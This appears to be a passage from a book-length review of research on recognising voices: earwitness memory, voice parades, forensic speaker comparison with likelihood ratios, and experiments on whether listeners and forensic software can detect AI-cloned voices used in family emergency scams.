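Shouting, whispering and deliberate disguise all make voices harder to identify. In a 1979 experiment by Reich and Duke, untrained listeners judged whether two recordings came from the same speaker. They were right 92% of the time when both samples were in the speakers' normal voices and 59% when one was disguised, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Crying also changes a speaker's pitch and voice quality.

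These experiments mainly show how often people fail to recognise the right person. Anything that makes a real daughter hard to recognise also means that a voice that doesn't sound like hers is weaker evidence that the caller is a stranger.

### Witnesses who heard a stranger once

Courts have relied on earwitnesses' memory for voices in far worse conditions than these. An earwitness is someone who heard a speaker, often during a crime, and whom the police later ask to identify the voice.

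Psychologists began testing earwitnesses because of the kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son. In 1935 a New Jersey court tried Bruno Hauptmann for the crime and sentenced him to death. At the trial, Lindbergh identified Hauptmann's voice as the kidnapper's, almost three years after hearing the kidnapper call out a couple of words. Hauptmann had a German accent, and nobody tested whether Lindbergh could tell his voice from those of other German speakers.

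In 1937, McGehee tested how long people remember a voice. Listeners heard a stranger speak and later tried to pick out his voice from those of five men, knowing he was one of them. After one day, 83% chose correctly. That fell to 80.8% after a week, 68.5% after two weeks and 57% after a month. After five months it was 13%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

The steep decline is less certain than it looks, because McGehee compared groups of different sizes and did not test whether the differences between them could be due to chance. Later researchers have generally found no statistically significant decline over delays of a few weeks. Papcun, Kreiman and Davis reported in 1989 that listeners' accuracy fell more sharply over four weeks for voices that other people had rated hard to remember.

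Suggestion can mislead listeners as badly as forgetting can. Milroy (1984) describes the case of Seamus Mullen, a Northern Irishman who faced trial in 1980. A witness identified Mullen's voice as that of an armed intruder and of a man who had made threatening calls to the family home. When the witness heard Mullen's voice, they knew that the police already suspected him. A jury convicted him largely on this identification. Experts later compared the family's recordings of some of the calls with a police interview and found that the caller had an Ulster-Scots accent, while Mullen had a Mid-Ulster one.

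### How a voice parade works

A voice parade guards against this kind of mistake by mixing the suspect's voice with those of other people, called foils. Police in England and Wales already held identity parades for faces, but in a ruling reported in 1999 and quoted in *A fair hearing*, the Court of Appeal said that their code of practice related "only to visual identification". Detective Sergeant John McFarlane and the phonetician Francis Nolan then developed a voice parade procedure for a case that reached court in 2002. The Home Office recommended it to all forces the following year, in Circular 057/2003, though it is not compulsory.

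Kirsty McDougall, a phonetician who prepares voice parades, explains how she does it in *Ear-catching versus eye-catching* (2021). She starts from the recording that British police make of their interview with the suspect. If the suspect's voice is so unusual that it would stand out in any parade, she advises against holding one. Otherwise she extracts short, self-contained phrases, such as "about half past three", and leaves out anything that reveals what the crime was. She joins the phrases in a jumbled order to make a 60-second sample, so that the witness hears the voice without following a story.

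The police also give her at least 20 interviews from unconnected cases, with people of similar age and ethnic, regional and social background. She chooses eight as foils, matching features such as accent, pitch and speed, and prepares their samples in the same way.

The phonetician then checks that the parade is fair. McDougall adds a test that the circular doesn't require, in which ordinary listeners rate how different each pair of voices sounds. If one voice stands apart from the other eight, the phonetician has to reconsider the foils. The circular recommends a further test with mock witnesses, who read a short summary of the case and rate how likely each speaker is to be talking about that crime. An extreme average rating for the suspect would suggest that a witness could pick him out without remembering his voice.

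At the parade, an officer tells the witness that the voice she heard may or may not be among the samples. She listens to all nine lettered samples before she decides, and can ask to hear any of them again.

Few witnesses go through this procedure. McDougall cites a survey by Robson (2017), who sent freedom of information requests to all 43 police forces in England and Wales about the years 2005 to 2015. Only four forces said they had used the procedure, and seven said they had a policy of not holding voice parades. The work is slow and expensive, and the police may struggle to find enough suitable foils while the witness's memory is still fresh.

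### When the right voice is missing

McGehee's listeners knew that the right man was among the five, but a real witness does not know this, because the police may have arrested the wrong person. McDougall and colleagues tested 271 people aged 18 to 40 using voice parades with and without the right man. Each person listened to a man for 60 seconds without knowing that a memory test would follow. They then spent five minutes looking for fruit names in a word puzzle, with background noise to stop them rehearsing the voice, before hearing a parade of nine men. Some listeners heard a parade that included the man, and others heard one in which another foil replaced him.

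The experimenters also varied how long each voice in the parade lasted. When the man was present, 45% of listeners picked him from 15-second samples, 36% from 30-second samples and 38% from 60-second samples. The differences were not statistically significant. Random guessing would have been right 10% of the time, since listeners could choose any of the nine voices or say that the man was not there.

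Accuracy was lower still when the man the listeners had heard was not in the lineup. The only possible error in that case was to pick an innocent man, so more than half of these listeners must have done so, although the experimenters had warned them twice that the voice might be absent. The foils were hard to rule out because the researchers had chosen the men who sounded most like the original speaker. Even so, many people seem to choose the closest match when they should choose nobody.

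In a parade, much of this error falls on the foils. If 63% of witnesses pick someone when the culprit is absent, and their choices are spread evenly over nine voices, only 7% of witnesses pick the innocent suspect, and the police know that the other 56% are wrong. When a witness hears one voice and has to say whether it is the culprit's, there are no foils, so every wrong acceptance counts against the suspect.

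The results also varied greatly from one speaker to another. With 15-second samples, 75% of listeners picked out the right voice for one of the six target speakers, but fewer than 29% did for each of two others. These percentages are rough because each comes from only five to nine listeners, but McDougall reasonably concludes that the results of the many earwitness experiments that use a single speaker may depend heavily on the speaker chosen.

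Because longer samples did not help, McDougall suggests cutting them to 15–30 seconds, which would save work and make more interviews usable as foils. She hopes stronger warnings about the consequences of a wrongful identification would make witnesses less ready to pick someone. Researchers still need to find out whether nine is the best number of voices, and whether witnesses would do better if they accepted or rejected each voice as they heard it.

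### How well confidence tracks accuracy

A witness's confidence is a poor guide to whether she has correctly identified a stranger's voice. Philippon and colleagues reported only a weak link between confidence and accuracy in 2007, and several earlier teams found none. Hollien, Bennett and Gelfer reported in 1983 that people were, on average, more confident in their false identifications than in their correct ones. Yet McAllister and colleagues found that mock jurors tend to be surer of their verdict when the witness is confident.

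In the experiment with 271 listeners, those who felt surer were somewhat more likely to be right. Most confidence ratings fell around the middle of the scale, so listeners seemed to know that the task was hard. In the 2015 telephone experiment, by contrast, listeners' confidence varied with the speaker but not with the sound quality. They were unaware of how much the change from telephone to studio sound had reduced their accuracy.

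Confidence is a better guide to accuracy when the listener knows the speaker. In 2001, Yarmey and colleagues found that confidence was strongly linked to accuracy for highly familiar voices, although not for whispered speech. Rose and Duncan also found that more confident listeners were more accurate. A mother who feels certain that she is talking to her daughter has nearly always been right, and she has had years of calls to learn to trust that feeling. None of these experiments tested whether confidence is still a good guide when the voice is cloned.

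### What carries over to a relative's call

Low scores in voice parades are weak evidence of how often a parent would recognise a child. An earwitness may have heard a stranger for a minute, while a parent has heard the child for decades and in many moods. An earwitness's memory also fades between the crime and the parade, which matters little for a mother who spoke to her daughter last week. The 98% score that Hollien and colleagues found among acquaintances is a better starting point for estimating a mother's accuracy than the roughly 40% in the parade experiment, though both come from tests with a short list of possible speakers.

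Earwitness research suggests that grandparents, whom the couples experiment left out, may be worse at identifying voices. Clifford, Rathborn and Bull (1981) found that listeners aged 16 to 40 identified speakers better than those over 40. Eriksson (2007) found that people under 60 picked a speaker out of a line-up better than older people did, but only when the test speech was unrelated to what they had heard before. Both studies used unfamiliar voices, and long acquaintance may make up for some of the difference, but it can't make up for hearing loss, which also becomes more common with age.

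Listeners' readiness to choose somebody probably carries over to cloned-voice calls as well. People chose a voice from a parade that didn't include the culprit, even though an impartial experimenter had told them he might not be there. Part of the reason may be that they barely knew the voice, but the university friends also accepted outsiders after two years of living together. A parent who answers the phone gets no similar warning. The caller names the relative, or prompts the parent to do so, and offers no other voices for comparison. The parent's position is closer to that of the witness in the Mullen case, who heard one voice and already had a name for it.

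## How experts and software compare voices for the courts

An earwitness compares a voice with a memory. If the police have a recording of the caller, an expert can instead compare it with a recording of the suspect, replaying them as often as she likes. This work, called forensic speaker comparison, helps a court decide whether the same person is speaking in both recordings. A mother makes the same kind of judgement, less carefully, within seconds of picking up the phone, and a voice clone undermines both judgements in the same way.

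### From two recordings to a likelihood ratio

The questioned recording is the one whose speaker is in dispute, such as a ransom call. The known recording is one that certainly contains the suspect's voice, often a police interview. The expert begins by stating two possible explanations, that the suspect was speaking in the questioned recording or that somebody else was. "Somebody else" has to mean someone from a relevant population, such as adult men who speak Australian English. If a caller has a Yorkshire accent and the expert compares him with British men in general, a suspect from Leeds will look like an unusually close match simply because he shares that accent.

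The expert then decides whether the recordings contain enough comparable speech. Yang and colleagues list what she should consider, including the language, the sound quality, the time between the recordings, and whether either speaker was ill, upset or disguising his voice. If a man whispers into a mobile phone in one recording and answers questions at a police station in the other, she may have too little to compare.

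*Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison and Enzinger, 2019) describes auditory, spectrographic, acoustic-phonetic and automatic approaches to the analysis. A phonetician who combines listening with measurement might compare the formants of the same vowel in both recordings, the pitch, the pace, and habits such as a lisp.

An automatic system turns each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers much like the one that cloning software uses. Another program scores how alike the two lists are, after allowing for differences such as a telephone line in one recording and an echoing room in the other. The system then calibrates that score using scores from many pairs of recordings already known to come from the same speaker or from different speakers. *Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023) describes the human role as little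 more than supplying the recordings and interpreting the output. When Gold and French surveyed 39 practitioners in 23 countries in 2019, however, about 41% used automatic systems, and all of those combined them with human analysis.

Whatever method she uses, the expert needs to know how similar the two voices are and how common their shared features are in the relevant population. The likelihood ratio combines the two. It is the probability of the evidence if the suspect was speaking, divided by its probability if someone else was.

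Suppose the man in a ransom call has a lisp, and so does the suspect. If the suspect made the call, there would be a 90% chance of hearing his lisp. Only 3% of men in the relevant population lisp. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.03 = 30, so the lisp is 30 times as probable if the suspect made the call as if another man from that population did. If the caller didn't lisp, the ratio would be 0.10 / 0.97, or about 1/10, which is evidence that the suspect didn't make the call. If both men lisped but so did 60% of the population, the ratio would be only 1.5.

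The probability that the suspect made the call depends on the other evidence as well as the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 30 does not mean that he is 30 times more likely to be the caller than not. If any of 100 men could equally well have made the call, the odds on the suspect begin at 1 to 99, and the lisp raises them to 30 to 99, a probability of about 23%. If phone records had already put the odds at 1 to 1, the same lisp would raise the probability to about 97%. The expert reports the likelihood ratio and leaves the court to weigh it with the other evidence.

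### Scoring the systems

Researchers test a system by giving it many pairs of recordings and checking its answers. A common score is the equal error rate, which was also used for the telephone panels. It is the error rate at the threshold where the system misses true matches as often as it accepts false ones.

The equal error rate is a useful summary, but it makes a system biased toward one answer look more accurate than it is, because the tester picks the threshold after seeing the correct answers. It also treats a likelihood ratio of 2 the same as one of 2,000, though a jury would give them different weight.

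The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, penalizes each answer according to its strength, expressed as a likelihood ratio (LR). The penalty is log₂(1 + 1/LR) when the two recordings come from the same speaker and log₂(1 + LR) when they come from different speakers. Cllr is the mean of the average penalty for same-speaker pairs and the average penalty for different-speaker pairs.

A ratio of 30 receives a penalty of only 0.05 if the speakers are the same but 4.95 if they are different, so a confident mistake is penalised heavily. A ratio of 1, which favours neither explanation, always receives a penalty of 1. A system with a Cllr of 1 is therefore no more useful than one that always answers "1", and a system with a higher Cllr is worse.

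### Tests under the conditions of a real case

The software's accuracy depends heavily on the recordings. Yang and colleagues cite a system with an equal error rate of 0.39% on VoxCeleb1-O, a standard benchmark, and warn against treating such figures as error rates for casework. Accuracy falls when one recording is much shorter than the other, or when the speaker shouts in one and speaks calmly in the other. Some people's voices have stayed hard to recognise through several generations of software.

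Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, note that calls for testing under casework conditions go back to the 1960s. In the forensic_eval_01 exercise, laboratories tested their own systems on recordings that reproduced the conditions of one real case. The questioned speaker was on a landline with other people talking in the background, and the known speaker was in an echoing interview room with a noisy ventilation system. The 61 test speakers were all Australian men, and their recordings gave 111 same-speaker pairs and 9,720 different-speaker pairs.

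*Multi-laboratory evaluation of forensic voice comparison systems* (Morrison and Enzinger, 2019) reports results for ten systems. Equal error rates ranged from 2.2% to 13.9%, and Cllr from 0.208 to 0.593. Systems that used newer technology did better, as did those the laboratories had tuned with recordings from the same conditions as the test.

The two scores sometimes ranked systems differently. The commercial system Nuance 9.2 had a lower equal error rate than VOCALISE 2017B (4.7% against 7.0%) but a worse Cllr (0.285 against 0.267). It separated speakers better but estimated the strength of the evidence less accurately, and a court needs a system that does both well.

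These results all come from one set of recordings that imitates one case, and Morrison and Enzinger say the ranking might change under other conditions. The length of the recordings alone makes a large difference. A later system, E3FS3, scored 0.21 on the full recordings, which lasted 46 seconds for the caller and 126 for the suspect, but 0.42 on a smaller set of 15-second extracts. The relative's voice in a family emergency scam may last only a few seconds.

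### Judges, juries and the machine

Courts have often assumed that anyone can compare voices. In 2013 a federal court in Puerto Rico refused to hear a voice expert because the jury was "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the voices itself. In common-law countries an expert may testify only if she can help the court do something it couldn't do as well alone, so it matters how well judges and jurors can compare voices.

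In *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (2022), Basu, Bali and colleagues tested 169 people from Australia, North America and Spanish-speaking countries. All were graduates, because judges are. Each heard 61 pairs of 15-second extracts from the forensic_eval_01 recordings. After each pair, they typed in how many times more likely the voices' properties were if there was one speaker than if there were two, or the other way round, which is in effect a likelihood ratio.

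Every listener did worse than the E3FS3 software, which had a Cllr of 0.42 (lower is better). The best listener scored 0.51, and 104 of the 169 scored 1 or higher, so a court would have done no worse by ignoring those 104. Knowing the accent helped somewhat, but most Australian listeners still overestimated how many pairs they would get right. About half of them rated their own ability lower after the test, without being told their results.

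The researchers then gave 57 new listeners the system's likelihood ratio for each pair, along with an account of how well it had done in testing. These listeners did much better than those who relied on hearing alone. But none beat the system's Cllr, and the best, with a Cllr of 0.43, were those who stayed close to its likelihood ratios. Basu and colleagues conclude that judges should rely on the validated system alone, since adding their own impressions will almost certainly make the result worse.

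That is a strong conclusion from one set of recordings. A reviewer objected that the listeners had no training and might not have understood what a likelihood ratio was. The researchers replied, fairly, that judges have no training either. One of the researchers, Geoffrey Morrison, directs a forensic consultancy, which is also relevant.

Compared with the software, more than 90% of the listeners leaned towards "different speakers". The researchers first blamed the poor recordings, which make one person sound like two. In the second part of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Basu, Weber and colleagues (2023) warned one group about the sound quality in advance and gave another group clean recordings, but both groups still leaned the same way. In the voice parades described in the earlier chapter, over half the listeners chose an innocent man when the right one was missing. People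 seem much more cautious when asked whether two voices match than when asked which voice they heard. A caller who sobs "Mum, it's me" claims an identity without asking the listener either question.

Juries might do better than judges because they can discuss what they hear. In the third part of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024) had 23 groups of Australians discuss 12 pairs of recordings by video call and agree on an answer for each. The groups did better than individuals, and better than the average of their members' separate answers. The E3FS3 software still did better than 18 of the 23 groups, as measured by Cllr.

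The results were much closer when measured by plain error rates. If an answer of "1" counts as a mistake, the system beat 13 groups, tied with eight and lost to two. If such answers don't count at all, it beat ten, tied with five and lost to eight. The test was also hard for the software because the 12 pairs included an unusually large share of those known to be difficult for it. Only one group was as large as a full jury, though Bali and colleagues saw no sign that larger groups did better.

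Trained phoneticians have kept up with software better than the public has. In older tests that Basu and colleagues review, one group of forensic practitioners matched an automatic system's error rate and another group did better. Automatic systems have improved a lot since then.

None of these listeners knew the speakers, so the series does not show that software is better than a mother at recognising her daughter's voice. Its results are more relevant to relatives who hardly know the caller's voice, such as a great-aunt who last spoke to the caller at a wedding.

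### Why there is no voiceprint

People sometimes explain a mother's confidence by saying that every voice is unique, like a fingerprint. The idea owes much to the word "voiceprint", whose history Yang and colleagues trace to the Second World War. In 1944 C.H.G. Gray and G.A. Kopp of Bell Laboratories wrote a classified report on using spectrograms to identify speakers in enemy radio traffic. They warned that emotion, microphones and disguise change a voice. They also wanted to find out how common each feature was in the population, one of the two things a likelihood ratio requires.

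Lawrence Kersta, also of Bell, dropped most of that caution when he made the method famous in 1962. His examiners compared spectrograms of ten common words by eye alone. He reported 99.65% correct identifications, in tests where the right speaker was always among the candidates. When he testified in the California case *People v. King*, seven defence witnesses opposed him. One was Peter Ladefoged, a phonetician who later failed to recognise his own mother from a recording. Ladefoged likened Kersta's tests with voice mimics to parlour tricks. In 1968 the appeal court rejected the evidence.

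Larger tests gave less impressive results. At Michigan State University, 29 examiners made nearly 35,000 comparisons. In conditions meant to resemble casework, they wrongly matched about 6% of different speakers and missed about 13% of true matches. FBI examiners later reported error rates below 1%, but they reached a decision in only 35% of comparisons. Courts disagreed for years about whether to admit such evidence, and by the late 1990s the method had largely disappeared from American forensic science.

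The term "voiceprint" is still in use. US federal law lists a "voice print" as an example of unique biometric data, and a Japanese police research institute describes identifying people by voiceprint.

Yang and colleagues object to inferring that each person has a unique and permanent vocal pattern from a system's ability to tell particular speakers apart in particular conditions, though they do not dispute that voices carry information about who is speaking. A speaker produces the sound afresh with each sentence, so a voice varies more than a fingerprint does. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels changed measurably between her Christmas broadcasts of the 1950s and those of the early 1970s. Different people's voices also overlap, so two recordings can be very similar without coming from the same person. Even an embedding, which engineers often call a voiceprint, contains traces of the words spoken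 and the line that carried them.

Some researchers still argue that every voice is unique. *Human Voice is Unique*, a 2025 paper by Singh and Raj, proposes a way to estimate the probability that two people have the same voice. Even if they are right that the probability is tiny, that would not help a court much, because the court has to work with fifteen seconds of noisy recording rather than the whole voice. It would not help against a clone either, because a good copy of a unique voice would still sound like its owner.

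### The third explanation

The likelihood ratio in the lisp example compared two explanations, that the suspect was speaking or that somebody else was. A clone fits neither well, because nobody with that voice said those words, yet the fraudster set out to produce a close match.

Suppose a family has recorded an emergency call in which a voice like their daughter's asks for money, and an expert compares it with genuine recordings of her. The probabilities below are invented. The middle column gives the chance of a match as close as the one the expert finds.

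| Explanation | Before the comparison | Chance of so close a match | After the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The daughter was speaking | 50% | 90% | 83% |
| Another woman was speaking in her natural voice | 40% | 3% | 2% |
| Software generated the speech from recordings of the daughter | 10% | 80% | 15% |

An expert who left out the clone would put the probability that the speaker is the daughter at about 97%. With the clone included, the match still nearly rules out a stranger, but it hardly separates the daughter from a copy of her voice, since the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1 (0.90 / 0.80). The probability of a clone rises from 10% to 15%, because it gains part of the probability that the stranger loses. As clones improve, the ratio gets closer to 1, and a better test of similarity doesn't help.

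The same problem arises for people accused of saying things. Yang and colleagues describe a case in Maryland in which a high-school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic comments in an AI-generated recording. His employer put him on leave, and police had to protect his home. An expert could have correctly found that the voice closely matched his, but that finding would not have helped him.

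In *Can Spoofed Voices Compromise an ASR system?*, Roegner, Werner and Braun (2026) tested how forensic software handles cloned voices. They recorded one German man on three consecutive days and made 60 clones of his voice, half with the commercial service ElevenLabs and half with an open-source model, Zonos. They compared the clones with his genuine recordings in Phonexia Voice Inspector, a program for forensic speaker comparison. The program judged the clone and the man to be different speakers in 81% of the comparisons.

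But 240 of the 300 comparisons set a clone against a single genuine recording. In those, the program rejected all the ElevenLabs clones and 90% of the Zonos ones. When the researchers combined four genuine recordings into one fuller sample, as an examiner with plenty of material might do, it rejected half of the ElevenLabs clones and none of the Zonos ones, or 15 out of 60 overall. One possible reason is that a clone resembles a speaker's average voice more than it resembles any single recording of him, but the experiment was not set up to show this.

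The percentages come from only one speaker, so they may not hold for anyone else. A program could also reject one clone and accept another made from the same material. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* (2025) reports that synthetic speech significantly degrades the speaker recognition systems that forensic laboratories commonly use.

Roegner and colleagues advise examiners to check that a recording is authentic before comparing voices. General-purpose deepfake detectors are one way to do this. Yang and colleagues argue for asking a narrower question, whether the recording is a fake of a particular person, because clones differ from the real voice in different ways for different speakers. *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features* (2025) takes that approach and concludes that detecting clones needs different methods from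 ordinary voice comparison.

An expert might look for features of speech that cloning software reproduces badly. According to Sun and colleagues, a program that speaks typed text may keep the right accent for common words and lose it on rare ones. Voice conversion carries over a person's timbre and average intonation, but not reliably the accent. Few systems explicitly model when a person's voice turns creaky or how much she stretches the last word of a phrase. Finding these flaws takes a fair amount of speech, so a few sobbed words would offer very little evidence. The flaws may also disappear as the software improves.

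Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes write in *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison* that forensic laboratories currently have no robust way to detect clones. Their team at the University of York is trying to develop one that combines human and machine analysis. They have recorded 16 people with southern English, Yorkshire, Scottish and Hong Kong accents, and are using ElevenLabs to clone their voices, both from typed text and by converting one speaker's voice into another's. They have not yet reported how often a trained phonetician can tell the clones from the originals, and Roegner and colleagues have not yet run their planned test of human listeners.

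## Whether people who know the speaker can hear that a voice is cloned

Several teams have played clones to ordinary listeners, most of whom had never met the speakers. The results depend heavily on whether the listeners were asked if a voice sounded like a particular person or if it sounded synthetic. A clone can do well on one question and badly on the other. For example, a clone of a daughter's voice may have her timbre with a faint metallic edge, or sound entirely human but more like her cousin.

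When a mother answers the phone, she normally considers only whether the caller sounds like her daughter. Until recently she had little reason to consider anything else, because software could not imitate an ordinary person's voice from a short recording.

### When the speaker is a stranger

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested the two judgements separately on one set of clones. They used recordings of 220 Americans, each answering 32 prompts through a web application. They cloned each voice from two of the answers with the commercial service ElevenLabs, then had the clone repeat the words of the remaining answers.

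In the identity experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether one person had spoken both. Nobody told them that some voices were synthetic. The median listener answered "same" for every pair of genuine clips from one speaker, and for 83% of pairs that combined a genuine clip with a clone of that speaker. Listeners were not simply answering "same" to everything, because the median was only 11% for clips of two different people, even though the researchers had used software to pair speakers with similar voices.

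In the naturalness experiment, 300 other people heard single clips and decided whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, and one in five did no better than chance on the clones. Longer clips and unscripted speech made the task easier, but a fraudster can avoid both.

Listeners recognized the speaker in a cloned voice about 80% of the time, but judged the clone to be human only about 40% of the time. People who aren't thinking about voice cloning probably accept as real many voices that they would call artificial if asked.

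Even when listeners are asked whether a voice is artificial, their answers are weak evidence. They called 60.8% of the clones artificial, but also 32.6% of the genuine voices, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. If a clone and a real person were equally likely beforehand, a listener's judgment that the voice is artificial would raise the probability of a clone from 50% to about 65%.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran a much larger test as an online game. Players heard a clip, replayed it as often as they liked, judged it real or fake, and then learned the answer. The 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements, and the fakes came from 138 systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% caught in a similar game in 2021, but they mistook 35.9% of the genuine clips for fakes, up from 27.3%.

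Müller and Choong conclude that people have come to distrust real speech and are not getting worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. That is plausible, though some of the genuine clips in the 2026 game came from collections that appeared after the 2021 game and may have sounded less clean. The hit rate stayed steady overall but varied widely between systems. Players caught 75.4% of the fakes from one older family of programs but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, almost exactly the rate Barrington and colleagues found for ElevenLabs.

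If the father with twenty urgent calls, two from fraudsters and eighteen from his children, did as well as these players, he would suspect one or two of the fraudulent calls and six or seven of the real ones. Practice would help him a little, but only if someone told him the right answer each time. Players scored 67.0% in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than fifteen rounds scored 71.0%, but the improvement stopped after about twenty rounds.

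Other estimates are similar. Yang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average accuracy of 62% on synthetic audio, though it used only eight results and had a wide margin of error. They also cite an experiment by Mai and colleagues in which 529 English and Mandarin speakers got 73% of clips right. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 experiments and found that many reported accuracies between 60% and 80%, and a few reported far lower ones.

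Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* makes a stronger claim, describing an experiment by Nadine Lavan's group in which clones of real people sounded as realistic to listeners as human recordings. Some individual clones could still be detectable even if clones in general are not, which may be why listeners in the other experiments did better than chance.

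### What listeners go by

Gohsen and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 30 people judged whether clips of four television newsreaders were real or cloned. Half the clips were clones. The team had trained each clone on at least an hour of speech and removed audible glitches by hand. Before the test, the listeners heard about 15 seconds of each newsreader's real voice. When they had nothing else to attend to, they were right 68% of the time.

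The researchers asked listeners to explain each answer. Listeners took a flat or robotic delivery, odd pronunciation and an uneven pace as signs of a fake, and lip smacks and breathing as signs of a real person. Hoarseness convinced some listeners that a voice was real and others that it was fake. One decided a voice was fake because it sounded irritated. Others thought the news sounded as if AI had written it, even though the real and cloned clips used the same words.

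Flat delivery is probably the best supported of these cues. Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Human Voice in AI*, note that clones often fail to reproduce a person's changes in pitch. A stranger can only compare the clone with people in general, and plenty of real people speak in a monotone, so someone who knows that the speaker's pitch normally varies a lot has a much better reason to be suspicious.

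Listeners can notice that something is off without concluding that the voice is synthetic. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of each utterance that they suspected of being synthetic. The participants did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, yet their ratings of how mechanical, expressive or clear each utterance sounded differed between real and synthetic speech.

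In the newsreader experiment, people who felt more confident were right more often, but the link was weak. Even those who gave the lowest confidence score were right 60% of the time when they had no second task. A parent therefore can't tell from how confident she feels alone whether she is one of the people who can hear clones.

### Famous voices

Every listener in these experiments judged a stranger's voice, or a newsreader's after a few seconds' introduction. The evidence that familiarity helps comes mostly from Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021), in *Hello, It's Me*. They asked 200 Americans to compare pairs of clips and say whether the same person was speaking in both, or answer "not sure". Some pairs contained a genuine clip and a clone, which the researchers made from 30 seconds of speech with the open-source program SV2TTS.

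Listeners correctly rejected the clone in 50.0% of answers when they had almost certainly never heard the speaker, and in 79.9% when the speaker was one of two famous Americans, Donald Trump and Michelle Obama. They accepted the clone as the same person in 17.3% of answers for the unknown speakers and 4.1% for the famous ones. In the remaining answers, they were unsure.

These figures, later quoted as "50% for unfamiliar voices and 80% for familiar ones", measure how well listeners judged the speaker's identity. Listeners did not have to say whether a voice was synthetic, so one who took the fake Obama for an impressionist, or for some other woman, was counted as correct. That would be enough to protect a family, because a mother who thinks "that isn't her" is safe whatever she believes about the cause. But it doesn't show that people who know a speaker can hear that a voice is synthetic.

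Brief acquaintance with a voice made no difference in Wenger and colleagues' study. After hearing between 30 seconds and two minutes of genuine speech from four other speakers, listeners rejected 50.3% of the clones of those speakers, the same rate as for complete strangers. The romantic partners in the earlier chapter also recognised each other far better than they recognised a laboratory voice, so whatever advantage familiarity gives seems to take much longer than a few minutes to build.

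López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, asked 28 Spanish listeners to classify clips as natural or artificial. For clips of Spanish celebrities in interviews, the listeners also said whether they knew the voice. They classified the clips correctly 76.7% of the time when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

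The clones in this experiment were much better than SV2TTS's. The researchers gave ElevenLabs one to two minutes of each speaker, generated at least three versions of every clip, and chose the most convincing. They then played the clone and the real clip of the same words to the same people. (The listeners never knew how many clips were artificial.)

The experiment was too small to settle the matter, though. It tested familiarity on 20 clips, which gave at most 560 answers. If about half came from people who knew the speaker, the gap between them and the other listeners would have had to reach roughly seven percentage points to stand out from chance, and more after allowing for differences in listeners' ability. The result is consistent with familiarity giving no advantage or a modest one.

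In the same study, listeners detected 71.1% of the cloned Spanish interviews but only 51.4% of the cloned Spanish audiobooks. Interviews are full of hesitations and half-finished words, which cloning software reproduces badly. People mostly know their relatives from this kind of spontaneous speech, but a prepared plea for help contains less of it for them to listen for.

In a third experiment, familiarity seemed to make cloned voices harder to detect. *Synthetic celebs, fabricated family*, by the Lancaster University doctoral student Hope McVean for CREST, a British security research centre, gives preliminary results from 120 listeners. They identified 63% of the AI-generated samples of Donald Trump, against about 73% for Linus Sebastian, who has a much smaller following.

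McVean suggests that a famous voice brings to mind the listener's opinions of the speaker, which then interfere with listening. One listener decided that a clip must really be Trump because the speaker was an "idiot". But the comparison involves only two speakers. The Trump clones may have been better, or his way of talking may be easier to copy, and either would produce the same gap even if listeners' opinions had no effect.

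### A professor and some friends

People seldom talk with Trump or Obama, so Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing a real acquaintance's voice when they cloned that of a professor at their own university, Offenburg, for *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*. They reported that, on average, only 37% of their 102 participants could distinguish the real voice from the fake one. Gohsen and colleagues, who describe the participants as familiar with the professor, list this result among those considerably below chance.

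That description is probably too harsh. The participants could answer "real", "rather real", "rather fake", "fake" or "no idea". If "rather fake" and "fake" both counted as correct for a clone, someone who picked at random among the five would score 40%, so 37% would be close to chance. Knowing a lecturer therefore doesn't guarantee that a listener will recognize his clone, but we can't conclude that it makes no difference, because neither account gives a figure for people who had never heard him.

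The professor's clone also reflected the technology of the time. The team used Tacotron 2, which Google published in 2018 and which had to learn each voice from a large set of recordings. Ten hours of Angela Merkel's speeches and interviews gave surprisingly good results. With two hours, about half the samples were obviously artificial, and with one hour, nothing was usable. A fraudster in 2021 would have found a professor who lectured online far easier to clone than a student's grandson.

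Friends are a better match for relatives, and Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) tested them in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*. They recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of adults who knew each other. Of these adults, 47 rated clips of their own voice and their friend's for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. A control group of 47 strangers rated the same voices.

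The strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. The friends rated the clones lower than the recordings, or about the same, for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. The more closely a clone seemed to resemble its owner's voice, the higher people who knew that voice rated it on every scale.

Rosi and colleagues suggest that cloning software pulls voices towards a common accent and style, which strangers tend to like. Sun and colleagues similarly describe a drift towards an average speaker. A friend notices that the person's own way of talking is missing from the clone, which sounds pleasant and slightly smoother to a stranger.

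The friends and the strangers judged the same voices, so differences between speakers can't explain this result, though they could explain the one for Trump and Sebastian. This is the best evidence so far that people who know a speaker hear something in a modern clone that others miss. But nobody in the experiment had to decide whether a voice was real, and someone could find a friend's voice slightly less trustworthy than usual without being nearly suspicious enough to hang up. The listeners who rated synthetic speech as different didn't recognise it as synthetic, and a friend on the telephone might likewise feel that something was off but blame the connection.

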